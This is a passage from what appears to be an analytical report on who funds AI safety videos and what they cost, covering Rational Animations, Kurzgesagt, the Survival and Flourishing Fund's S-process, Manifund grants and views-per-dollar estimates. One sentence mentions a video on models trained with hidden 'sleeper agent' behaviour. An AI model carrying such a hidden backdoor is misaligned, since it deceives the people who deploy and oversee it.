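The script that Writer published is about 1,800 words long, or around 12 minutes at an ordinary speaking pace. If the studio spent about $1.49 million in 2024, half of the original two-year grant, and all of it went on eight videos of that length, each video cost about $186,000, or about $16,000 per finished minute. If the reduced grant had to last the full two years, each video cost about $93,000, or about $8,000 per minute.

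Both versions of the estimate could be far off. They leave out other grants and client income, which would raise the cost, and any work on short clips or the following year's videos, which would lower it. The eight videos also vary in length. Still, the estimate supports what Writer told Kiely about animation. A writer who spent 100 hours on a script at the top advertised rate would earn $15,000, or 8% to 16% of the total. A $5,000 contest prize would be at most 5%.

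Animation on this scale also takes a long time. In 2023 the studio wanted to try short vertical videos because its main videos took too long to keep up with events in AI. In 2024 it planned to cover recent research as well as the classic topics, but mostly failed to do so. It made four AI safety videos that year, of which two were stories and two explained older papers. Writer blamed slow production for most of this, and said the studio was reorganising its work to make more videos and stay closer to current developments. He did not say whether the client work that began in March 2024 had taken up any of the animators' time.

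### Output and audience

The reorganisation seems to have worked, at least at first. In his posts, Writer announced six videos between January and mid-July 2025, compared with eight in all of 2024. The subjects also shifted towards AI safety. In the last months of 2023, two of the five videos he announced were mainly about AI safety, and the others covered extreme poverty, uploading a human mind to a computer, and forecasting. Half of the 2024 videos were mainly about AI safety, as were five of the six in the 2025 posts. The sixth was about information that does harm when it spreads. Another AI video followed later that year, about how the company Anthropic trains and detects "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour.

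So Open Philanthropy's money increasingly paid for AI safety videos, although the stated purpose had not changed since 2021. In the first funding period, the channel had a different focus. In September 2022, Writer listed the channel's six videos on humanity's long-term future, two of which were about when we should expect to meet aliens. AI safety was still "becoming" the top priority in June 2023.

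Subscriber numbers are available for three dates that roughly match the funding periods.

| Period | Subscribers at the end | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to mid-2023 | Over 150,000 | About 5,000 |
| Mid-2023 to April 2025 | 351,000 | About 9,000 |
| April 2025 to August 2026 | 470,000 | About 7,000 |

The first figure comes from a comment on the hiring notice by a teacher who had assigned many of the videos to a class on the psychology of effective altruism. The teacher wrote it soon after the $1,000,000 grant, so that money had contributed almost nothing to the audience the comment describes. Before then, funders had given the channel $285,000, the Infrastructure Fund's grant, and whatever FTX had paid. Growth then sped up as the grants became larger and the animation improved, and slowed a little once most of the videos were about AI. The slowdown might reflect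 the narrower subject, but a change in YouTube's recommendations or one or two hits in the earlier period could also explain it.

Total views are less informative. Ascani reported 32 million views in the post about the board, when the channel had 450,000 subscribers. Excluding the old Game of Life clip, the channel's videos had about 28.7 million views by August 2026, a total that includes videos on AI safety and all other topics.

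The same teacher noted under Rational Animations' hiring notice that some of the videos had passed a million views by mid-2023. They did so before AI safety was the channel's main subject. The studio has not published viewing figures by topic, so a funder who wanted to know how many people had watched an explanation of AI risk would have to check each video.

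## What has the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended a total of about $4.4 million for AISafety.info, the question-and-answer site linked to Robert Miles, the media company HitRecord, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid Miles. SFF's public tables don't show whether any of this money funded a particular video. They list no grant to Miles's channel or to Rational Animations, so they don't explain the million dollars or more in the studio's accounts that has no firm public source.

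### How the S-process divides money

In the S-process, each evaluator, called a Recommender, gives every application a marginal value function. This is a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, given how much money the applicant already has. The curve normally falls because an organisation spends its first money on what it needs most. In a 2021 round, Recommenders set the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between.

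According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), an algorithm then goes through the Recommenders in turn, each time giving a small sum ($1,000 in the 2021 round) to the applicant that Recommender would most value giving another dollar. The Recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which applications to discuss, and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, separately decides how much to defer to each Recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

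Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 to allocate in turns of $10,000. One applicant, an animation studio, wants $20,000 for a film. Ana loves the idea but sees little value in giving the studio more than $20,000, and Ben thinks the film is worthless. The other applicant, a newsletter they both quite like, could use the whole $60,000. They score each additional $10,000 as follows.

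| | Studio, first $20,000 | Studio, beyond $20,000 | Newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Ana gives her first two turns to the studio and her third to the newsletter. Ben gives all three of his turns to the newsletter. The studio gets $20,000 and can make its film, and the newsletter gets $40,000. If Ana and Ben had averaged their scores first, the newsletter would have won every turn and taken all $60,000.

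The newsletter gets less money if a third applicant proposes a course that Ben scores at 10 and Ana at 0. Ben then spends his whole $30,000 on the course, so the newsletter gets only Ana's last $10,000, although it still has the highest average score of the three.

SFF intends this result. It designed the S-process to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everybody is excited to fund, and it warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion. The argument for this approach is that an excellent but unusual project may look poor to most evaluators, so a committee that needed agreement would reject it. The drawback is that one evaluator's mistake can lead to a grant, because the others have no veto. They can publicly disendorse a recommendation, and SFF marks these disendorsements with asterisks. The Charter Cities Institute had two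 asterisks in 2024, but SFF still recommended $119,000 for it.

That year SFF also introduced a partial counterweight, a simulated evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). It uses the average of everybody's values and has its own share of the money. It accounted for about 9% of the funding recommended in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table, $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, came from the simulated average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a larger recommendation of $1,607,000, but none of it came from the average, and almost all of it came from the Freedom Track, a group of three Recommenders. A video maker applying to the fund would therefore gain more from one evaluator who thought video was badly neglected than from several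 who thought it was a reasonable idea.

### No entry for either channel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of recommended grants, from 2019 to the main round of 2026, doesn't include Rational Animations or Miles's channel.

SFF doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so the two channels' absence doesn't show whether they applied and failed or never applied. An application can also fail before the Recommenders consider it, because SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who first obtain a Speculation Grant, a faster award made before the round ends. Rational Animations may have had little reason to apply while Open Philanthropy was paying for its animation.

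The list also leaves out dozens of awards from 2023, including two linked to Miles. It covers only grants that SFF recommended through the S-process or its Initiative Committee, so it would not include any money Tallinn gave privately. SFF planned to announce the results of more rounds in autumn 2026. But a large grant to either channel through an ordinary round would probably be on the list by now.

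### The AISafety.info entries

SFF has used several names for what appears to be the same site.

| Year | Name in SFF's tables | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Miles AI Safety Info | $97,000 | To be announced |
| 2023 | Stampy's AI Safety Info | $99,000 | To be announced |
| 2024 | AI Safety Info | $60,000 | General support |
| 2026 | AISafety Info | $30,000 | General support |
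| 2026 | AISafety Info | $132,000, plus up to $26,000 in matching funds | General support |

These SFF recommendations total $418,000 before any matching funds, more than the $302,575 the LTFF paid for Miles's own work. He may not have received the full amount SFF recommended.

The two 2023 awards came through Lightspeed Grants, a funding round run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, had argued for Miles's first two grants at the LTFF. About five evaluators assessed the Lightspeed applications, and there is no public record of who favoured the two AISafety.info awards or why.

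Lightspeed and SFF ran their rounds at the same time with different groups of evaluators. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and he asked SFF to include Lightspeed's results in its own announcement. Lightspeed's share was $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that SFF expected the funders to distribute. Lightspeed decided its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. SFF's own evaluators added nothing to either AISafety.info award.

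The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists the total for each Lightspeed award, followed in brackets by the part that belonged to the first instalment. Stampy's AI Safety Info is listed at $99,000 ($75,000), which leaves $24,000 for the second instalment. Miles AI Safety Info is listed at $97,000 ($0), so its whole award was due in the second instalment.

Both entries list the purpose and receiving charity as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", so the names are the main evidence of what the money was for. Many Lightspeed entries join an applicant's surname to a project, as in "Carey AI Safety Research", so "Miles AI Safety Info" probably means that Miles applied for money for the site. Since Stampy is the site's robot mascot, both names suggest the money was for written questions and answers, and neither refers to video.

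SFF's full list omits both awards, along with every other award in that announcement whose purpose SFF had not yet stated. This looks more like a record-keeping issue than a sign that the grants fell through, but the payments are unconfirmed.

The awards could still have helped the channel indirectly. If Lightspeed paid some of the site's costs, Miles could have spent more of his 2023 LTFF grant or his own time on videos. People outside the project can't tell whether he did without seeing his budget.

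### How to read the 2024 entry

The 2024 round's entry for AI Safety Info is easy to misread. It lists a total of $47,000, with a Speculation Grant of $60,000 in brackets next to it. The total consists of $20,000 recommended by the Main Track, the largest group of evaluators, $4,000 recommended by the Freedom Track, and $23,000 from the simulated average. The Fairness Track recommended nothing.

An organization is due the larger of its Speculation Grant and its final recommendation, not the sum. If the Speculation Grant is smaller, it counts as an advance on the recommendation. The AI Futures Project, for example, had a recommendation of $505,000 and a Speculation Grant of $190,000, so it was due $505,000 in all. If the Speculation Grant is larger, it replaces the recommendation. AISafety.info had a recommendation of $47,000 and a Speculation Grant of $60,000, so it was due $60,000, which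 is the amount on SFF's full list.

The site's early grant was $13,000 more than the later evaluation recommended. No one with much money to allocate strongly supported the site. Almost half of the recommendation came from the simulated average, which suggests that the evaluators saw some value in the site but mostly preferred to spend their own shares elsewhere.

The charity Ashgro was to receive the money for "general support of AI Safety Info". The site's team could have used money given on those terms to make a video, but the wording is no evidence that they did.

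In 2025 SFF recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, the nonprofit with ties to Miles's online discussion group, but did not list the site. In 2026 it recommended another $150,000 for a site called AISafety.com, for "general support of AED", which is apparently the same nonprofit. This money may have helped viewers who wanted to learn more, but its stated purpose wasn't to make videos.

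AISafety.info appeared on the list again in 2026, in two rows, both for general support through Ashgro. In the smaller one, Tallinn's share was $17,000 and Dustin Moskovitz's was $13,000. In the larger one, Tallinn's share was $64,000 and Moskovitz's was $68,000. Tallinn also pledged $26,000 in matching funds in the larger row, which he pays only if the site raises money from other donors. SFF doesn't explain why there are two rows.

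### HitRecord

The largest SFF grants that may have paid directly for media went to HitRecord, a company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt that makes films and other work with online contributors. In 2024, SFF listed grants of $500,000 and $700,000 to HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC, both funded by Tallinn.

The combined $1.2 million is about four times what the LTFF paid for Miles's own work and more than 40% of the latest published total for Open Philanthropy's grants to Rational Animations. If HitRecord spent most of it on video, Tallinn was one of the larger funders of AI safety video, even though he supported neither of the two main channels.

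HitRecord's money came from the Initiative Committee, which SFF set up in 2024 to make grants "on its own initiative", without needing a proposal or application, according to SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The money did not go through the S-process, so there is no table of evaluators' recommendations for HitRecord. SFF's list doesn't give the committee's reasons either. The two grants account for about 7% of the roughly $16.6 million listed for the committee that year.

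The stated purpose of both grants is "general support". The committee was sometimes more specific about other grants, such as $300,000 to the Topos Institute for "CatColab development" and money to other recipients for prototypes of a particular kind of computer chip control. For HitRecord, it didn't name a film or series or specify a number of videos. The recipient's name makes the subject clear, but not the format.

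Spending by HitRecord AI Safety Project is also harder to follow than spending by Rational Animations, which has a US charity whose basic finances are public. HitRecord AI Safety Project is a limited liability company, so it doesn't normally have to publish its tax returns. Calculating its cost per video would require its own accounts and a list of what it made with the grants.

### The route through the Long-Term Future Fund

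SFF has also recommended three grants to the LTFF: $675,000 in the first half of 2021, $1,417,000 in the second half of that year, and $692,000 in the second half of 2023. They total $2,784,000, all from Tallinn. The 2023 figure combines $564,000 from SFF's own round with the second instalment of a Lightspeed award. It leaves out the first instalment, so the LTFF may have received another $69,600.

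At most $203,575 of this money could have reached Miles, through LTFF grants of $82,000 in January 2022 and $121,575 in July 2023. The LTFF made its 2019 and 2020 grants to him before SFF first recommended money for the fund. SFF's 2023 recommendation probably came too late to affect the July grant, but the fund may still have had SFF money from 2021.

Nobody can trace the money more closely, because the LTFF pooled its donations. If a fund received $1 million from Tallinn and $2 million from other people, then paid a video maker $90,000, an accountant might assign $30,000 of the grant to Tallinn because he supplied a third of the pool. But that would only be a convention, since nobody set aside particular dollars for the video maker.

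Without Tallinn's million, the fund would presumably have cut its least promising grants. The video maker would still have received the full $90,000 if they were near the top of the list, but might have received nothing if they were near the bottom. Some other donors might also have given more if Tallinn had given less, which makes the effect of his gift harder to estimate.

For Miles, the second approach probably gives an answer close to zero, at least for 2023. The LTFF's standard was unusually high when it approved his grant, so with a little less money it would probably have rejected somebody else first. But the fund hasn't published a ranking of its applicants that would confirm this.

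In the second half of 2021, SFF recommended $699,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which had paid for Rational Animations' first animator. SFF's money could not have funded that grant, because the studio already had it by the spring of 2021.

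## Which other video makers did these funders support?

Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel and design studio that makes educational videos on many subjects, far more than the total of its published grants to Rational Animations. It agreed three contracts with Kurzgesagt between December 2021 and May 2023, worth about $7.3 million in all. It also funded some much smaller projects and a new animation studio, which it stopped supporting after about two years. Since 2025, most of the newly funded video makers whose support is public have been presenters or makers of short clips. Their funding has come mainly through smaller bodies such as the funding platform Manifund.

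### Kurzgesagt

| Date | Amount | What Open Philanthropy ordered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | €2,413,800 ($2,649,936) | Videos over two years, plus translations |
| March 2022 | €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) | Short videos for platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts |
| May 2023 | €1,600,000 (about $1,700,000) | More videos |

The 2021 contract was for videos on topics relevant to effective altruism and to improving humanity's long-run future. Kurzgesagt also planned to translate existing videos into several languages other than English, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*. The notice neither lists the languages nor specifies a required number of videos.

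Open Philanthropy has also published the value of the same contract as $2,855,224. The euro amount is identical in both versions, but the exchange rates work out to about $1.10 and $1.18 to the euro, so the gap of about $205,000 probably comes from the date of conversion rather than a change in Kurzgesagt's payment. The revisions to Rational Animations' 2024 grant might reflect a change in payment.

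The order for short videos was less restrictive, since only some of them would feature the funder's subjects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*. Part of the money presumably paid for clips on other subjects. Open Philanthropy may have wanted to help Kurzgesagt build a TikTok following that would later watch videos on the funder's subjects, or Kurzgesagt may not have wanted to fill a new format with one client's topics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy returned to the original brief with a smaller contract.

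None of the three notices includes terms on editorial control, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy chose the topics, read drafts, or only paid for videos within a broad area. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the 2021 notice before publication, so they could have added a line about their independence. On its website, Kurzgesagt offers a standard arrangement in which a credited sponsor covers the production costs of one video, and it promises that experts check every video. Open Philanthropy's contracts may have worked similarly, but they covered years of output rather than one video.

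Open Philanthropy didn't publish its reasons for choosing Kurzgesagt, though audience size is an obvious one. Kurzgesagt claims to reach more than 25 million people in nine languages, while Rational Animations had 470,000 subscribers in August 2026. A funder who pays an established channel gets that audience at once, but most of those people came for other subjects, and the funder's videos are a small part of what they see.

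None of the contract notices mentions AI or lists the finished videos, so the $7.3 million can't be counted as funding for AI safety videos or tied to any particular Kurzgesagt video about AI. AI falls within the broad subject of humanity's long-run future, as does Kurzgesagt's 2022 video about a book on longtermism, which a Rational Animations reader compared with the smaller studio's version. But a contract on these terms could have produced many good videos about the future with very few of them about AI.

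### The 2021 call for outreach projects

Rational Animations' first grants came from an open call for proposals. In *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel (2021) invited applications from anyone who wanted to grow the community of people trying to improve the long-term future. They published the call on 16 July 2021, four months before the grants. Zabel also investigated the first Kurzgesagt contract.

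Open Philanthropy wanted to fund programmes for promising people aged about 15 to 25, such as summer schools, workshops and scholarships. It also wanted to fund projects that would share careful material on effective altruism, rationality or global catastrophic risks with many people. Its call listed YouTube channels, podcasts, online courses, magazines and books as suitable formats, and gave Robert Miles's channel as an existing example of such a project.

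The examples of new projects included collaborations with well-known YouTube creators. Bergal and Zabel found YouTube attractive because creators have different audiences, which makes it easier to reach the sort of people who tend to become interested. The Kurzgesagt contract followed five months later and closely fits this description, although its notice doesn't attribute it to the call.

Their main evidence was a survey of about 200 people whom Open Philanthropy's advisers considered capable of valuable work on the long-term future. Most had recently changed careers in a way the funder approved of. On average, they first came across effective altruism or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age to do so. The writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were among the ten strongest influences on their careers. On one measure, Bostrom's work alone had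 68% of the impact of the most influential organisation.

This is reasonable evidence that ideas can change careers without a personal introduction, but weaker evidence for video, because the three strongest examples are all people known mainly for writing. The survey's respondents had already taken an interest, so it can't show how many others read the same books and did nothing. But Bergal and Zabel added that particular videos and pieces of writing had been central for many of the people they had talked to.

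They also thought that spreading existing work with a strong record might do more good per unit of effort than making something new. This is a reason against paying a new studio to write and animate its own scripts. It applies less to Rational Animations, which adapts some of its videos from existing essays, but a studio without such material would have to show that its new work was good enough to justify the cost.

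Open Philanthropy was wary of outreach that misrepresented the ideas or presented them carelessly, because it could alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. Publishing in some countries also carried political and social risks. Even so, Open Philanthropy wanted to keep the bar for applying low. Applicants began with a brief proposal, could request three months of funding just to develop an idea, and could propose budgets of millions of dollars a year. With their permission, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund would also see the application.

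By August 2022, the programme had received 94 applications, about 24 of which were unrelated to its subject. Of the remaining 70, Open Philanthropy funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to the other two funds, according to its *AMA*, a post inviting questions about the programme. It therefore funded about 36% of the relevant applications, while the LTFF funded fewer than one in five during its 2023 funding shortage. Open Philanthropy said at the time that good applications were scarcer than money.

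The 25 grants totaled just over $5 million. Two animation studios, Rational Animations and Should We Studio, received $2,605,000 combined, about half of the total if it includes both. A third video maker, Gaëtan Selle, received a $50,000 contract to make videos in French about longtermism. Bergal and Zabel had encouraged work in languages other than English because it was likely to reach people who had few other chances to encounter these ideas.

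Open Philanthropy has since replaced the call with two programmes. One is for building capacity to address risks from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes the other as covering global catastrophic risk, effective altruism and other topics. A channel about AI risk therefore no longer has to apply to the same programme as a general introduction to effective altruism.

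### Should We Studio

Should We Studio received the largest known video grant from the 2021 call. In January 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $2,320,000 over two years for animated videos introducing effective altruism and related ideas, according to *Should We Studio — Video Production*. This was about eight times what Rational Animations had received two months earlier.

The studio received its next and last grant, of $245,000, in October 2023. Good Ventures' *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)* calls this an "exit grant", a term funders use for a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other supporters, finish its work or close. At the rate of the first grant, the money would have lasted about two and a half months.

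The two grants total $2,565,000, but neither notice lists a finished video, a channel or an audience figure. There is also no published reason for ending the support. The studio may have produced too little, or its videos may have attracted too few viewers. The funder's priorities were also moving towards AI, while Should We Studio's purpose was to explain effective altruism in general. The collapse of FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, had made effective altruism harder to promote.

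Rational Animations had a similar format to Should We Studio, the same funder and money from the same call, but its funding grew. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,000,000 five months before Should We Studio's exit grant and announced a larger award four months after that grant. Rational Animations already had a channel and an audience when it applied, and it was turning towards AI safety. Those advantages could explain why the two studios fared differently, but only Open Philanthropy's own assessments could confirm this.

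### Large funders since 2025

The large funders have made few known video grants since 2025, even as AI safety funding has grown. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made 226 public AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025 and might give $1 billion in 2026, according to rough estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. None of its known grants is a successor to those it made for Kurzgesagt or Rational Animations.

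Open Philanthropy also made a smaller grant of $30,000 to Sincxpress Education for an online course on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its decisions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*, which copies the funder's record, the grant would support a course on the teaching platform Udemy and free educational material on YouTube. The audience is probably people who already want to learn a technical skill, so a low view count would matter less than it would for a general introduction to AI risk.

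The apparent lack of larger grants may be misleading. Open Philanthropy typically didn't publish notices of contracts and described the Kurzgesagt notices as exceptions. If Coefficient Giving has kept this practice, it could have commissioned a large series of videos in 2025 or 2026 without announcing it. Video funding can also be hard to identify when it goes to organisations that do other work, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which runs the channel AI in Context. The HitRecord awards from the Survival and Flourishing Fund raise a similar difficulty.

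When the LTFF closed in 2026, it had not issued a payout report for a long time, so there are no published reasons for any video grants it made in 2025 or 2026. EA Funds reported, when it announced the replacement fund, that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Open Philanthropy's three contracts with Kurzgesagt were worth about a fifth of that total.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, could support a presenter but probably not a big studio. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it expects awards above $300,000 to be rare. Miles's largest LTFF grant, $121,575, would fit within the usual range. Rational Animations' 2024 grant would be too large even at its reduced amount, because the new fund doesn't expect to give anyone more than about $1 million in the foreseeable future.

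Some former LTFF managers planned to keep making grants part time through Lightcone Commons, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the case for Miles's first two grants, announced the fund in 2026. It uses the S-process, with initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. It plans four rounds a year, so video makers would get an answer sooner than in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly rounds.

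### Small grants through Manifund

Manifund works differently from the large funders. Austin Chen, who co-wrote the platform's 2025 analysis of AI safety YouTubers, founded it in 2023. Applicants post proposals publicly, and anyone can comment or offer money. Manifund also gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who decide independently what to fund. A grant can go through in days. In 2025, the platform made 234 grants totalling roughly $6 million, an average of about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants averaged about $1.8 million.

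Michaël Trazzi makes short clips from interviews with prominent people in AI and posts them on TikTok and YouTube, with support of about $2,000 a week through Manifund. Some clips explain catastrophic risks directly, and others convey only that AI is becoming important. Trazzi thinks most people need to hear about the subject several times before they act, so a clip can be useful even if the viewer doesn't click on anything afterwards.

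A week of clips at that price costs as much as 8 to 15 seconds of finished animation, based on rough estimates of Rational Animations' costs in 2024. A funder can therefore try the format for a month and stop if it isn't working. The comparison doesn't show which is better value, because a clip is cut from somebody else's interview and a viewer may watch it for only a few seconds. Trazzi has disputed the figures that Manifund's analysts used to judge the clips.

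Manifund's regrantors also gave $85,000 in August 2025 to a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future bit by bit as AI takes over economic and political roles. Manifund lists a $20,000 grant from December 2025 for a YouTube channel about progress studies, which examines how societies become richer and more capable. That channel isn't an AI safety project, but the grant suggests that regrantors are willing to fund a presenter in a neighbouring field.

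One proposal had raised no money six days before its deadline. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked for up to $55,000 to pay about 100 small creators, each with 10,000 to 100,000 followers. Akshyae Singh's organisation, Explainable, would turn a research paper into a short brief. Creators would present it in their own way, and Explainable would check the result for accuracy before publication.

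Singh's plan would have paid creators $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views in its first week, $200 for one with up to 100,000, and $400 for one with more. Singh estimated the cost at about $2 to $4 per thousand views, but a video with fewer than 25,000 views would cost more, up to $20 per thousand at 5,000 views. Very popular videos would cost the funder little per view, because the payment would not rise above $400.

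Paying creators by views also brings back the pressure to chase a large audience, which Miles had hoped grants would remove. Under Singh's scheme, a creator could double their fee by choosing a more provocative angle. Early examples included clips about whether an AI would favour Christians over atheists and how much it valued Donald Trump's life. Both draw on a real research question about what preferences AI systems have. The accuracy check might catch a false claim, but it would do less to stop creators from choosing topics that give viewers a strange idea of what the field studies.

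### The fellowship planned at Mox

In 2025, Mox, a San Francisco workspace linked to Manifund, announced a paid fellowship for new AI safety video makers. Twenty people would work there full time for three months on long YouTube videos, podcasts, short clips, or any other format they chose. The organisers justified the plan with an estimate that each dollar already spent on such videos had bought about two hours of viewing.

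The fellowship went ahead as the Frame Fellowship, but it was smaller and shorter than planned. Singh and Chen ran it for eight weeks between January and March 2026. They accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants, according to Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, although Mox counts 12 creators. The mentors included Miles and people from AI in Context.

The advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. Yet one successful applicant asked the public for money on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs, saying there was little time left to raise it. The organisers later admitted that reimbursements and visa paperwork took much longer than they had planned. Fellows without savings may have needed cash before the programme could repay them.

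The first group made more than 260 pieces of content, with an estimated 7 million views. Each fellow averaged about three pieces a week, and each piece about 27,000 views. At that pace, most of the pieces must have been short. Many fellows' audiences grew by a factor of two to twelve, though a small account can grow twelvefold and still reach few people. Some fellows also organised protests or built tools for contacting politicians.

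The organisers reported these figures in a post that also asked for donations and applications for the next round. The post doesn't include a budget, so the cost per view is unknown. A better sign of the fellowship's value is that 60% of the fellows went on to receive grants, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which could have spent their money elsewhere. But ControlAI was already a partner of the fellowship, so at least part of this support came from an organisation with an interest in its success.

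The organisers concluded that they should focus on inputs they could control, especially making more videos and testing ideas faster. Miles has done nearly the opposite, releasing videos sporadically. Frequent publishing suits a newcomer who is still learning what holds an audience, but it is harder to combine with months of reading technical papers. The fellows said that eight weeks was too short.

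The next round was longer, running for ten weeks from 7 September to 15 November 2026. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* introduced its 14 participants. Many already had media experience, including a former CNBC correspondent, a BBC and CNN video journalist and a founder of a channel with a million subscribers. Six would each work with a named organisation, such as the Center for AI Safety or the research training programme MATS, to bring its work to a wider audience.

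The fellows' plans included street interviews, investigations of harm that AI has already caused, a reality show pitting people against AI, and technical explainers modelled on 3Blue1Brown. None of the 14 descriptions mentions a plan for an animated series. The fellowship is short, which favours people who can film themselves or someone else and publish the same week, and a small grant can pay for that.

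Animation still accounts for most of the known funding for video. By the latest published amounts, Open Philanthropy gave Kurzgesagt, Rational Animations and Should We Studio about $12.7 million, more than 40 times what the LTFF paid for Miles's own work. Nearly all of that $12.7 million dates from before 2025.

| Recipient | Funder or programme | Amount | Type of payment | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
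| Kurzgesagt | Open Philanthropy | About $7.3 million | Contracts | Animation, short videos, translation |
| Rational Animations | Open Philanthropy | $2,790,355 in the latest published figures | Project grants | Animation |
| Should We Studio | Open Philanthropy | $2,565,000 | Project grant, then exit grant | Animation |
| HitRecord | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.2 million recommended | General support | Not stated |
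| Robert Miles | Long-Term Future Fund | $302,575 | Mainly support for his time | Presenter |
| Gradual disempowerment film | Manifund regrantors | $85,000 | Project grant | Feature film |
| Gaëtan Selle | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | Contract | Videos in French |
| Sincxpress Education | Open Philanthropy | $30,000 | Project grant | Online course and YouTube lessons |
| Michaël Trazzi | Manifund | About $2,000 a week | Project grant | Short clips |
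| Frame fellows | Frame Fellowship | Not published | Stipend and expenses | Mostly short videos |

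## How much viewing did a dollar buy?

Rational Animations ranked only eighth in a public comparison of AI safety channels by viewing per dollar, despite the money spent on animation. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published the comparison on 12 September 2025, after a couple of weeks of part-time work. They hoped to start a "GiveWell for AI Safety", a set of open estimates that donors could check and change, like those GiveWell publishes for global health charities. They began with YouTube because anyone can see the videos and most of the viewing figures.

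Both men had a stake in the subject. Chen runs Manifund, which funds some of the channels they compared, including Michaël Trazzi's clips, and Abramovitch is one of its regrantors. Doom Debates, Liron Shapira's debate show, which they also ranked, asks for donations on Manifund in *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. Chen acknowledged at the start that Manifund might do more with video, and Mox promoted its fellowship for new creators by citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. These interests would give the two men a reason to find that video in general is good value, but they don't seem to have favoured Manifund's own grantee, since Trazzi's clips ranked at or near the bottom.

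### Counting the minutes and the dollars

The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one person watching one minute of video. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel and multiplied them, then assumed, based on conversations with creators, that people watched 33% of each video. A 12-minute video with 100,000 views thus counts as about 400,000 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch also asked creators for their own figures and used those when they sent them, usually as screenshots.

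The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Abramovitch first assumed that people watched half of each video on AI Species, Drew Spartz's channel. Spartz told him that 30% to 35% was more realistic and sent the real data. The script estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel, but Miles later reported 46.4 million, 47% more. If the script's view count was right, people were watching nearly half of each of his videos.

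Austin and Abramovitch counted equipment, editing, and the market value of unpaid work as costs. AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours channel, spent $50,750 on its one major video and about $75,200 on staff time, for a total of $126,000. Spartz spent $100,000 on his videos, and Abramovitch added $100,000 for a year of Spartz's work.

Abramovitch then subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. This greatly raised the score of the interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, which had cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000. Its score was based on the remaining $250,000 and would have been a third as high at full cost. If the podcast had covered all its costs, Abramovitch would have had to divide by zero, and he admitted that it "somewhat breaks my formulas". The net figure is reasonable for a donor who wants to know what a donation buys, but it is less useful for judging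 whether podcasts are a cheap way to get people's attention.

### Minutes per dollar before any weighting

In a comment on Austin and Abramovitch's analysis, Michael Dickens listed the views per dollar for ten channels. He also published two averages that combined views with viewer-minutes, which can be used to approximate viewer-minutes per dollar.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (approximate) |
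|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 350 |
| AI Species | 35 | 345 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 19 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

The reconstructed minutes could be off by 10% or more, especially near the bottom of the table, where Dickens's rounding matters most. For the AI in Context video, the table implies an average of 9.7 minutes per view. That is close to the 9.4 minutes implied by 80,000 Hours' later *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, which gave about 1.4 million hours from 8.9 million views.

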